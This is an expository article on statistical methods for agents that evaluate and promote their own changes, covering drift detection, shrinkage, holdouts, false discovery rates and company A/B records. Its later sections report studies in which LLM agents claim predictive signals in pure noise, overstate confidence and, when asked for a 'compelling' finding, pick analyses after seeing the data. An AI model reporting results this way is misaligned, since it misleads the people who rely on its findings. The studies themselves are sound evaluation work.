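Suppose an agent passes half of its tasks and someone scores it on 200 new tasks every day. The standard deviation of the daily score is 3.5 points, so the limits are at about 39% and 61%. If nothing changes, a score falls outside them about once in 370 days. If the agent's true pass rate suddenly dropped by three standard deviations, or 10.6 points, the change would take two days to detect on average, while a drop of 3.5 points would take about 44 days.

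A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small shifts sooner by adding up deviations in the same direction. A common version subtracts half a standard deviation from each day's deviation before adding it to the sum, resets the sum to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds five standard deviations. This version detects the 3.5-point drop in about 10 days on average and raises a false alarm about once in 465 days.

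These alarms are reasons to investigate. A low reading does not show whether the agent, the tasks or the judge changed, and restoring an earlier version helps only if the agent's latest change caused the drop.

### How far to move towards a new reading

A control chart assumes that the process is stable until something disturbs it. Often the true value drifts a little all the time, and an agent that waits for an alarm falls behind. The local-level model describes this situation with two equations:

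true value today = true value yesterday + drift

reading today = true value today + noise

The drift has variance q and the noise has variance r, and both average zero. The best estimate moves a share K of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

The reasoning is the same as for shrinkage. Let P be the variance of the error in the old estimate, including today's drift. A surprising reading comes partly from that error and partly from noise, so the share worth believing is K = P/(P + r). After the update, the error variance is K × r, and tomorrow's drift adds q. In the long run, P settles at K × r + q. Substituting this into the formula for K gives

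K² + (q/r)K − q/r = 0

and therefore

K = ½ × [√((q/r)² + 4q/r) − q/r]

The last column below shows how many readings the estimate needs, on average, to cover 90% of a sudden shift.

| Drift variance ÷ noise variance | Share K | Readings to cover 90% of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never |
| 0.001 | 3% | 73 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 7 |
| 1 | 62% | 2 to 3 |

For example, if daily readings have 3.5 points of noise and the true pass rate drifts by about 0.35 points a day, the drift variance is one hundredth of the noise variance. After a reading 10 points below its estimate, the agent should lower the estimate by only about 1 point. Rule 2 of the funnel corresponds to adjusting by 100% of the gap, which makes sense only if drift is much larger than noise.

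An agent that gives all past readings equal weight adapts too slowly when conditions change. If conditions shift after 100 readings, its estimate needs 900 more to move 90% of the way to the new level, compared with 23 when K is 10%.

An agent can estimate q and r from its record, because the difference between two readings k days apart has variance 2r + kq. When q is one hundredth of r, that variance is 2.01r for readings one day apart and 3r for readings 100 days apart, so an agent with a short record can't tell slow drift from no drift. Since a 10% correction does so little harm on a stable process, a small correction seems a reasonable default when the agent must track a changing value. But a promotion is all or nothing, so the agent should apply the small correction to its estimate and replace the incumbent only when that estimate justifies it.

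Language models may already discount old evidence without anyone choosing the rate. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave models 100 rolls of a die whose favoured face changed halfway through. A formula that gives older rolls progressively less weight matched the models' predictions better than one that weights all rolls equally. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and every sequence contained a shift, so the result may not apply to larger models or stable conditions. Still, it is a reason to calculate estimates in code instead of letting an agent judge them from its log.

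### What anytime-valid tests promise when the effect changes

The betting test limits the risk of promoting a candidate that was never better than the incumbent, but it doesn't protect against one that was better only for a while. Suppose novelty lets a candidate win 18 of its first 24 disagreements. With λ = 0.5, its wealth reaches 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁶, or about 23, which is enough for promotion. If the candidate then wins only 45% of disagreements, the agent is left with the worse option even though the test worked correctly.

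Confidence sequences have a similar limit, because an average over the whole experiment can hide a recent reversal. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs one for the average effect on all the users so far, and the guarantee holds even if the effect differs from user to user. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives an approximate version for large samples. Suppose a change has an effect of +6 points on each of the first 10 days and −1 point on each of the next 20, with equal traffic every day. The average effect after 30 days is (60 − 20)/30, or about +1.3 points. An interval around +1.3 correctly describes that average, even though the change has been harmful for the last 20 days.

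To check whether a gain has lasted, the agent can start a new test on data collected after the first few weeks. It has to choose the start date in advance, because searching for a favourable window would again mean selecting for luck. Even a good recent result predicts future performance only if conditions stay roughly the same.

### Discounting old data or detecting a change

*DARLING* (2026) reviews the two main approaches that bandit algorithms use when conditions change. Some algorithms continuously give less weight to old data or discard it after a fixed time. Others keep all their data until a test detects a change, then restart.

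Discounting multiplies the weight of every old result by a factor γ at each step. *ParetoBandit* (2026) uses discounting when choosing which language model should answer each request, because providers sometimes update their models without notice. With γ = 0.9, the newest reading eventually gets 10% of the weight, as in the local-level example.

*Ballad* (2026) describes a sliding window for a search that chooses among several language models to propose improvements. A model that helps early may stop helping once the search has moved on. The algorithm gives each model the score

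average result in the last W rounds + β × √[log(min(t, W))/n]

where t is the current round, n is how often the algorithm chose that model in the window, and β controls how much it explores. It picks the model with the highest score. Any model that it has not tried in the last W rounds automatically gets another turn, so an early failure does not exclude it for good.

Any method that forgets old readings limits how precise the estimate can become. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the estimate can never be more precise than an equal average of 19 readings, however long the agent runs, so some small gains will stay undetectable. Restarting the estimate only when a change is detected avoids this limit while conditions are stable, and it works well for rare, sudden shifts such as a new version of a judge. Discounting is better for gradual drift, which may never make a single day look different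 enough to trigger an alarm.

If an agent runs a control group at the same time as the versions it tests, it can often keep old comparisons between them even when it should discard their old scores. In Amazon's marketing data, the daily results of all the messages rose and fell a great deal, but the differences between them were more stable.

### Minimum run times and long-term control groups

A minimum run time is the simplest protection against short cycles, and for most products it should cover whole weeks. Slow effects need longer tests. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up exponentially, a one-week test measures about 15% of it. In an experiment that varied the number of advertisements on Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than double those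 after two months.

Longer tests are expensive, so researchers try to predict the later effect from early data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses many completed experiments to learn how effects develop. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Xiaoyue Li, 2026) combines groups of users who entered a test at different times and fits a curve to the changing effect. It also estimates the total value gained or lost over time, because a change whose final effect is neutral may already have driven some users away. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop were cautious about complicated prediction methods. They often found it hard to improve on using the early effect on the same metric as the prediction, and few companies have enough long experiments to learn a better rule.

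Old experiments can also affect new ones. At Microsoft, one bug gave users such a bad experience that their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later, according to Kohavi and colleagues. An agent that reuses the same groups for its next test could mistake this leftover difference for a new effect. Randomly reassigning users to groups before each experiment spreads the leftover effect across both versions.

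A long-term control group, or holdout, tests many promotions together. A company keeps a small share of users on the old version while everyone else receives each new feature, and later compares the two groups. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* gives a typical share of 1% to 5%. Spotify has seen features that each won their own test reduce the total benefit when combined, though it gives no figures. At Facebook, most product teams on the main app start a new holdout every six months, according to Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*.

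An agent that improves itself can do the same by keeping its first version unchanged and running it beside the current one on new tasks. Suppose it has made ten promotions, each with a measured gain of 2 points, but the current version beats the first by only 8 points, not the 20 those gains add up to. The 12-point shortfall could be due to lucky promotions, gains that faded or improvements that overlapped. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that the agent's record overstates its progress.

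Holdouts become less useful with age. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* warns that shared systems can expose the control group to some of the new features, which hides part of the difference between the groups. People in the control group also miss real improvements, so companies replace the group periodically and usually still give it urgent fixes. An old software agent run on a private test set can stay unchanged for longer, as long as the tools it depends on still work.

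## What company experiment records show

An agent needs to know how often similar ideas work to decide how far to shrink a measured gain and to estimate how many of its promotions are false. It has no record of its own at the start of a run, but large companies have tested people's ideas for many years. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi (2026).

### How often ideas work

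Most tested ideas fail. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected published success rates, meaning the share of tested changes that a company believes truly improved its main metric. They used these rates to calculate the false positive risk, which is the probability that a significant improvement comes from a change with no effect. If r is the success rate, then

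false positive risk = 0.025 × (1 − r) / [0.025 × (1 − r) + power × r]

The formula uses 2.5% because only half of the false positives from a two-sided test at the 5% level look like improvements.

| Source of the success rate | Success rate | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Avinash Kaushik (web analyst) | 20% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
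| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Netflix, Booking.com, Google Ads | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |

For example, with a success rate of 10% and 80% power, 1,000 tests produce 80 real wins and about 22 false ones, so 22% of the wins are false. In the earlier example, the agent had the same success rate but 50% power, and 47% of its wins were false. That share would have been 31% if 2.5% of worthless candidates had passed its test, as they do here, but the test was one-sided and 5% passed.

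Kohavi and colleagues found books on A/B testing, and documentation from the testing platform Optimizely, that confuse the false positive risk with the p-value.

The success rates are rough because companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true effects. It also matters whether a published rate is the share of ideas that truly work or the share that won a significance test. If 10% of tests are significant wins, at most a quarter of those wins can be false, whatever the power, because worthless changes produce wins in at most 2.5% of tests. The 53% in the table applies only if 10% of ideas truly work, and tests with 20% power would then produce wins only about 4% of the time.

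A company can estimate its true success rate from its win rate, w, by rearranging the same formula:

r = (w − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

With 1,000 tests, 80% power and a win rate of 10%, the estimated success rate r is 9.7%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. A greedy agent's promotions give a much less precise estimate. If it promotes 48 of 100 candidates, at the acceptance rates calculated earlier (44% for no gain and 87% for a gain of 4 points), the estimated success rate is about 9%, but the standard error is 12 points. A true success rate of zero would fit this record about as well as one of 20%.

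Low power makes a very large improvement especially suspect. GuessTheTest, a website that publishes case studies, reported that a new landing page had raised conversions (the share of visitors who take the desired action) by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The test had recorded 3 conversions from 82 visitors on the old page and 12 from 75 on the new one. Detecting a relative improvement of 10% would have taken about 41,600 visitors per version, and with about 80 per version, the test had about 3% power to detect it. Kohavi and colleagues calculate a false positive risk of 63%, even if new ideas succeed as often as they do at Microsoft. They had never seen an improvement in conversions near 337% in tens of thousands of tests at four large companies.

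The paper recommends showing the false positive risk next to the p-value and repeating surprising experiments. In a note on the paper, Kohavi adds that Airbnb's search team used a threshold of 0.01 and repeated any experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. An agent could follow the same rule, and only a minority of candidates would need a second test.

### Do people stop when they see a win?

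The table assumes that people check each test's results only once. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) examined whether they do. P-hacking means changing an analysis or its stopping time until the result is significant. The study looked only at stopping times.

The data came from Optimizely before it introduced tests that allow for peeking. Of 9,214 experiments that began in April 2014, the study kept 2,101, from 916 customer accounts. Its exclusions included experiments that compared identical pages or had long gaps in traffic. Half of the remaining experiments ended within 19 days. Customers could stop an experiment whenever they liked, and a dashboard showed them each version's "chance to beat the baseline", which was actually 1 minus a one-sided p-value.

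The dashboard rounded this figure, so an experiment at 89.4% showed 89% and one at 89.6% showed 90%. Two such experiments differ only by luck, so if people stop those showing 90% much more often, they are probably reacting to the displayed number. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. In the analyses that found an effect, the odds that a customer would stop the experiment that day jumped by a factor of five to eight near 90%.

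Whether a jump appears depends on how close to the threshold an experiment must be to count, so Berman and colleagues tried 15 distances and fitted both straight and curved trends on each side. At a lenient 10% significance level, they found a jump at the 90% threshold in 9 of the 29 analyses that produced a result, and at the 95% threshold in 5 of 29. They argue that straight lines suit narrow ranges and curves suit wide ones, which is roughly where the jumps appeared. Still, choosing among so many analyses makes a chance finding more likely, which is the problem the study set out to measure.

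Another model estimated that 57% of experimenters stopped because of the 90% mark. The figure comes from the 373 accounts with experiments close to that mark, so it may not describe the other 543. The estimate also depends on the model. A revised version in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) put it at 73%.

*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2025) examined 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform and found essentially no p-hacking. If firms often stopped experiments as soon as a result became significant, too many final p-values would fall just below the threshold and too few just above it. This pattern did not appear in the p-values for each experiment's chosen metric, or in the more than 16,000 p-values covering all metrics.

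The 2020 working paper *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* used daily results from a slightly larger set of experiments to test how often this approach would detect early stopping. It simulated firms that checked once a day and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. If firms had intended to do this in 30% of experiments, the method would have detected it at least 95% of the time. The detection rate fell to 76% at 20% of experiments and to about 20% at 10%. The method could therefore have missed occasional stopping. It could also have missed firms that waited several days after the first significant result, since by then the p-value would have moved away from the threshold.

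According to the working paper, there are several possible reasons for the different findings. Optimizely had a free tier for at least part of the period, while every firm on the other platform paid a monthly fee and may have had more skilled analysts. Berman and colleagues studied "engagement", which counted any click on the page. The other study looked mainly at purchases, where a false win costs a firm more. A more cautious dashboard does not explain the difference, because the second platform moved a metric into an "actionable" section once its p-value fell below 0.05.

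Some people probably stop an experiment at a lucky moment, while others, with more skill or more to lose, probably do not. Given the disagreement, reports of this habit in people are not enough reason to assume that an agent has it.

In the simulation data, about 30% of the experiments had a p-value below 0.05 on at least one day, and half of all the experiments ran for 28 days or longer. Based on Pocock's error rates for repeated looks, daily checks could have produced nearly as many such results even if none of the changes had any effect. An agent that treated each one as a discovery would therefore learn little about which changes worked.

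### How many significant results are false

The dispute about stopping affects the false discovery rate less than one might expect. Berman and colleagues estimated this rate from the distribution of p-values. When a change has no effect, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while real effects mostly produce small p-values. Large p-values therefore come mainly from changes with no effect. For example, if 36% of p-values were above 0.5, about 72% of the changes would have no effect.

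By this method, about 73% of the experiments had no true effect. Of the results that reached the 90% mark in either direction, 38% were false, compared with 27% at the 95% mark. To isolate the effect of stopping, the researchers recalculated each result using the effect measured one day before the experiment ended. Among experimenters who stopped because of the 90% mark, the false discovery rate was 33% using the earlier measurements and 42% using the final ones, or 40% in the revised version. So a third of these results would have been false even if nobody had timed the stop to a favorable result, mainly because so few of the changes had any effect.

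Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, confirmed this with 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. Three methods gave false discovery rates of 18% to 25% at the 5% significance level and 28% to 37% at the 10% level. About 70% of the effects were truly zero, and they conclude that this explains the high rates better than low power does. Power still matters, because if 70% of changes do nothing, tests with 80% power would have a false discovery rate of only about 13% at the 5% level.

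A change that has an effect may do harm. In the first Berman study, a model of the effect sizes estimated that 77% of the tested changes had no effect, and described the effects of the rest with a bell curve centred slightly above zero. About 56% of that curve is above zero, so about 13% of the tested changes were real improvements. This figure is within the range of success rates companies report, but it may be a little high because the study used only the best-scoring version from each experiment.

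That study also estimated the expected loss from a false discovery at 1.95% of the metric, assuming that an experimenter who believes a false win skips one further experiment. An agent in a loop would usually keep testing after a false promotion, so its loss would come from building later candidates on a change that did nothing.

### Adding up the gains from launches

Companies often add up the measured gains of every change they launched in a year to estimate what their experiments were worth. The total is usually too high because of the winner's curse. In 2018, Lee and Shen studied such totals at Airbnb and compared them with a held-back control group. Chou and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the true effects of launched changes are probably smaller than the recorded gains.

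The size of the excess follows from the normal distribution. Suppose a change has true effect θ and its measurement has standard error s. The company launches it if the measured gain is more than z standard errors above zero. On average, the experiment then adds this much too much to the total:

excess = s × φ(z − θ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Consider 100 experiments with z = 1.96, of which 90 have no effect and 10 have an effect large enough for 80% power (2.8 standard errors). In units of s, the launched changes have a true total of 22.4. The 90 worthless changes add an average excess of 5.3 and the 10 real ones add 2.8, so the company records a total of 30.5, which is 36% too high.

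Suppose instead that the 10 real effects are smaller, at 1.1 standard errors, so that each test has 20% power. The excess is still 8.1, but the true total falls to 2.2. The company would record a gain more than four times the true one. An agent that tests small changes on a few hundred tasks is closer to this second case.

### Splitting each experiment

Coey and Cunningham proposed experiment splitting in 2019 as a way to measure this exaggeration from a company's own records. The method randomly divides the users in each past experiment into two halves. One half serves as the original experiment and the other as a repeat of it.

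In the shrinkage example, true effects vary by 2 points and the standard error is 3.2, so each half has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A change that gains 10 points in the first half will gain about 1.6 in the second, on average. Across many experiments, the company can fit a line or curve that predicts the second half from the first. It can also estimate the variance of true effects from the average covariance between the halves. Neither method requires knowing the size of the noise, which an agent often underestimates when the same users return each day.

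The method also avoids the main drawback of holding back data, because the company splits only its old experiments, to learn how much to shrink results, and uses all the data from a new experiment to decide. It has to shrink the new result less, since the larger sample makes it less noisy. In this example, about 28% of a result from all the data is real on average, compared with 16% of a result from half the data.

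Shrinkage corrects the estimate for one experiment. A company also has to choose its acceptance rule, and experiment splitting can help with that too.

### Comparing launch rules at Netflix

Chou and colleagues used their cross-validation estimator to compare rules on 123 past Netflix tests, most of them attempts to increase engagement through changes such as better recommendations. The company's main metric responds slowly and is hard to measure, so teams decide with a proxy that moves more in a short test. The study compared three rules:

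- Launch the version with the largest significant gain in the old proxy.
- Launch the version with the largest significant gain in a new proxy.
- Launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that its gain in either proxy is significant.

The obvious way to compare the rules, applying each to the old tests and adding up the measured gains in the main metric, can favour a bad proxy. Very engaged users also tend to keep their subscriptions, so if chance puts more of them in one group, both the proxy and the main metric rise in that group. A rule based on the proxy then appears to improve the main metric when it has only selected groups that happened to contain more engaged users. Clickbait is an extreme case, since it can raise engagement without making anyone more likely to keep their subscription.

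For a rule that launches every version with a positive proxy result, the uncorrected estimate is proportional to

covariance of the true effects + covariance of the noise

while the real gain is proportional to the first term alone. In the standard settings of the study's simulation, the two terms are equal, so the uncorrected estimate is twice the real gain, even with a million users in each group. Cross-validation with ten parts removes the second term and comes out only about 3.5% too low.

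On the Netflix data, the third rule looked far better than the second in the uncorrected totals, but the two were about equal after cross-validation. Part of the third rule's apparent advantage probably came from giving each version two chances to be significant. Compared with the old rule, the third rule still raised the estimated gain in the main metric by about 33%. The p-value, between 0.07 and 0.09, missed the usual threshold, but Chou and colleagues judged that the possible gain was large and the change easy to make, and Netflix adopted the rule.

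The 33% may be somewhat too high, because the team also tried other rules that the paper leaves out, and cross-validation does not correct for picking the best of several rules on the same 123 tests. An agent that tuned its own acceptance rule this way would have the same problem and should check the chosen rule on later experiments.

All three rules require a significant result, so the study doesn't show whether 5% is the right threshold. According to the study, launching only when p is below 0.05 generally fails to maximize a company's main metric, but the research it describes is divided on whether the threshold should be looser or stricter. Sudijono and colleagues argued in 2024 for much looser thresholds when a few ideas have very large effects, which is also when Azevedo and colleagues favour many small experiments. Kohavi and Chen argued that year for stricter thresholds when false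 discoveries are expensive.

Chou and colleagues propose that each company choose its threshold by trying different ones on its past tests. For each threshold, the company would choose launches using part of the data, measure their gains on the rest, and subtract the cost of launching. This may take many more than 123 tests, because two thresholds lead to different decisions only on borderline results. The company would also need to split the data into many parts, because holding out a large share at once would make a strict threshold look worse than it is.

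### Replaying old experiments with an agent

An agent could start with a success rate from these records and update it as its own results come in. The published rates may not match the agent's own, however, because they describe ideas that people thought worth testing live. An agent that tests hundreds of easily produced variations may have a lower success rate, and one that first screens its ideas offline may have a higher one.

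The method for comparing rules may transfer less well. It assumes that launching one change doesn't affect the value of the next. Chou and colleagues consider this reasonable at Netflix, where teams plan many modest tests far in advance. In an agent's loop, each promotion changes the incumbent and often the next proposal too, so the gain from a different acceptance rule can't be calculated by applying it to the old candidates one at a time.

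Researchers could still use daily records to study when an agent stops an experiment, by showing it one day of an old experiment at a time and asking whether to launch the change, drop it or wait. The working paper's simulation did this with a fixed rule in place of an agent. This kind of replay could show whether an agent tends to stop when a p-value falls below 0.05, but it could not continue if the agent asked for more data than the firm collected. It also would not show which launches were mistakes, because the true effect of each old change is unknown.

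## Tests of agents on problems with known answers

Unlike old company experiments, simulated data can show which of an agent's decisions are mistakes, because researchers decide in advance whether there is a real effect. They then count how often the agent reports one.

### Forecasting returns that no one can forecast

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly returns on an investment. Three agents ran on commercial models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra), and the fourth ran on Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download. Each sample contained 700 months of returns and eight other series that might help predict them. An agent could make up to 40 calls to run code and try different forecasting models. It then reported whether it expected its model to beat a simple benchmark, the average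 of all past returns, over the next 360 months. The instructions allowed it to conclude that no model would.

In 110 of the samples, nothing could predict the returns. In another 80, one of the eight series was a real but weak predictor that explained 1% of the variation. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same samples, with a separate regression for each series and for the average return over the past year. Liu corrected for the nine tests with Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction.

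| | Reports success, no signal | Reports success, weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | 56% |

All four agents found predictability in noise at least twice as often as the test did. The samples may have been a little harder than usual. Liu checked 80 of the 110, and in 51% of those the best series looked significant on its own, before any correction, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation. This could also partly explain why the test's error rate was 8% instead of the intended 5%.

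The agents were also overconfident in their models. When Opus reported success, it estimated on average a 59% chance that its model would beat the benchmark, but the model did so only 41% of the time. For Terra, the figures were 66% and 35%. When Liu reran the commercial agents on some of the same samples, two runs reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time. A user who reruns an agent until it reports success therefore adds another round of selection.

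### Comparing detection at the same error rate

Opus and Terra found more of the weak signals than the regression test did, but this does not make them better at finding signals, because an agent that always reported success would find all of them.

To separate an agent's skill from its tendency to report signals, Liu relaxed the regression test until its false positive rate matched the agent's, then compared how many real signals each detected. Terra, for example, had a false positive rate of 42% in the 80 no-signal samples used for this comparison, so Liu compared it with a regression test relaxed to the same rate. Liu set the relaxed threshold once with 8,000 new simulated samples and once with the samples the agents had analysed.

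| | Difference in detection, new samples | Difference in detection, agents' samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −10 points | +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −10 points | −1 point |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −3 points | +11 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −42 points | −26 points |

For the three commercial agents, every difference is small enough to be due to chance. They seem to tell signal from noise about as well as a regression test with a very loose threshold. Qwen3-32B was clearly worse, reporting success almost as often without a signal as with one.

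The setting favours the regression test because there was never more than one real predictor and its effect was always linear, which is the pattern the test is designed to detect. An agent that can build more complicated models might have an advantage on messier data. In the weak-signal samples, a forecaster who used a commercial agent's model whenever the agent reported success, and the historical average otherwise, would have reduced squared forecast errors by about 0.16%, compared with 0.23% for one who followed the regression test.

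### What one sentence of instruction changes

In the first experiment, nobody told the agents how much evidence to require. In a second, Liu told the commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried, but did not say which test to use.

| | False positives without → with the sentence | Detection without → with the sentence |
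|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

(Liu ran Sol and Terra again without the sentence in case the models had changed, so their starting figures differ slightly from those above.)

On the samples with no signal, the sentence changed 100 decisions from success to no success and none the other way. Opus became roughly as good as a conventional test. It found 45% of the weak signals, while a regression test with the same low error rate would have found about 39%. Sol and Terra became much stricter than necessary. Sol found 6% of the signals and Terra found 15%, while a regression test with a false positive rate of 1% would have found about 25%.

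If one sample in ten contained a weak signal, about 80% of Opus's reported successes would be false without the sentence and about 35% with it. With the sentence, Sol would make very few false claims but would miss about 15 of every 16 real signals. Anyone who uses such an instruction therefore needs to check the rates of both false claims and missed signals.

A sentence in the instructions can also shift the agents' threshold, even if it states no rule. Liu gave the agents 160 samples, some with a signal and some without, under three sets of instructions. One set added that earlier research pointed to a real signal, another added that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and the third added nothing.

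| | Sceptical sentence | No sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

A flaw in this set of samples let some of Terra's models exploit repeated sequences of returns. Counting all of those cases against the finding still leaves a gap of 42 points between the optimistic and sceptical sentences for Terra, down from 53.

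Some response to such a sentence is reasonable, because earlier research should affect an analyst's prior. But the optimistic sentence came with every sample, with or without a signal, and it also increased false positives. An agent's own record of many lucky promotions could have a similar effect, though Liu did not test this.

### Asking an agent for a finding

Asking an agent for a finding can lead to more false findings than adding a hopeful sentence to the prompt. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested agents on simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54%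 of the trials and GPT-6.1 Sol in 88%. The highest rate among four frontier agents was 98%.

An agent can get such numbers without doing anything unusual. With 18 independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would be significant at the 5% level in 60% of trials (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Overlap between the outcomes in a real trial lowers this figure, but the agents could also choose subgroups and control variables, which raises it.

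Some agents noticed the problem and corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve it because they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data. In a separate analysis of real survey data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on random parts of the data and found that it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis gave a significant result.

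The damage is smaller when the agent has fewer choices. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on 240 randomized experiments each, none of which had a real effect. The models had ten rounds to improve an analysis and saw the estimated effect after each. They could change only which facts about users' earlier behaviour the analysis adjusted for, so every version estimated the same effect on the same people. They reported a false effect in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for their first analyses, written before they saw any results. When they had to commit to an analysis for each batch of users before seeing that batch's outcomes, the rate was 6.8%.

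### New candidates or second readings

In these tests, the agents had all the data from the start. An agent in a loop also decides what to measure next. If a candidate scores well, the agent can test it again to check whether the score was luck, or test a new idea instead.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, built a simulated laboratory called Wellocate to study this choice. An agent searches for the best of 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters that stands for a variant of a protein. Only 7% of the strings work, and the simulator rejects orders for the rest. The agent gets 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. A reading typically differs from the candidate's true value by about 7%, and some measurements fail. After the last round, the agent names one candidate, and that candidate's true value is the agent's final score.

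Karim and Keon tested five language models without tools. Each round, the model received the full history of orders and readings. They also wrote a simple script that re-tests its best candidate once a round and otherwise tries untested strings that differ from it by one letter. On a computer-generated set of candidates where the best possible value was 8.76, the results were:

| | Measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
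|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 |

All five models did worse than the script, but for different reasons. The shortfall in the final choice has two parts:

best possible − final choice = (best possible − best measured) + (best measured − final choice)

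The left part is the exploration loss, which is large when the agent never measured a really good candidate. The right part is the selection loss, which is large when the agent measured one but chose another because of the winner's curse.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 lost 0.94 to 1.04 through exploration, compared with 0.67 for the script, but almost nothing through selection. They tried few candidates and measured them well. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as widely as the script but lost 0.38 through selection, compared with the script's 0.23. In 78% of its runs, it had measured its final choice only once.

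### Why some agents re-tested so much

Karim and Keon found that heavy re-testing had a cause other than caution about noise, although it looks like caution. They gave the three models that re-tested most a running summary with the number of readings, the average and the standard error for each candidate. This should have helped if the models had been losing track of their results. Neither the summary nor an explanation of where good candidates tend to be changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points.

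A list of ten untested candidates close to the best ones worked much better, sharply reducing re-testing in all three models and leading them to better candidates. The models had been running out of new strings to try because they had to invent each one and the simulator rejected most of their guesses, while it always accepted an order for a known candidate. When Karim and Keon removed the noise, so that a second reading gave no new information, these models still spent at least half of their measurements on re-tests.

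The list helped most on data from a real protein, GB1, with the letters scrambled so that the models could not rely on memory. Without the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per run. Adding it raised the true value of their final choices by more than three points, on a scale where the best candidate scores 8.76.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. When Karim and Keon replayed its runs and used the last four measurements to re-test its leading candidates, they recovered at most about a quarter of the selection loss. By then the model had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, and four more measurements were too few to identify the best one.

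The right amount of re-testing depends on how close the leading candidates are compared with the noise. In the computer-generated set, the ten best differed by less than a third of the typical noise, so a single reading could easily put them in the wrong order. In the GB1 data, they were spread over about three times the noise, and the best script hardly re-tested. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested more than that script, using 11% of its measurements there. A fixed quota of re-tests would therefore suit some problems and waste measurements on others.

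### Searching on after the evidence is clear

Agents can also judge evidence correctly and then fail to act on that judgment. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on questions that required two facts from a small collection of paragraphs. An agent had eight actions in which to search and answer. In some runs, a broken search tool returned only paragraphs about other subjects. After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect what the agent did next.

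Every model asked about the broken tool's results called them useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right because its training had already given it enough information.

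Most of the obvious remedies changed when agents stopped but did not make them respond to the evidence. When the smaller models were told they had eight actions, they usually answered on the eighth, and when the limit was 16, they waited for the sixteenth. A written rule to answer after five useless results worked only partly, and the smaller models did not stop based on a running count of useless results. Software around the agent that blocked further searches after the fifth useless result did work, raising every model's success rate when a tool was broken.

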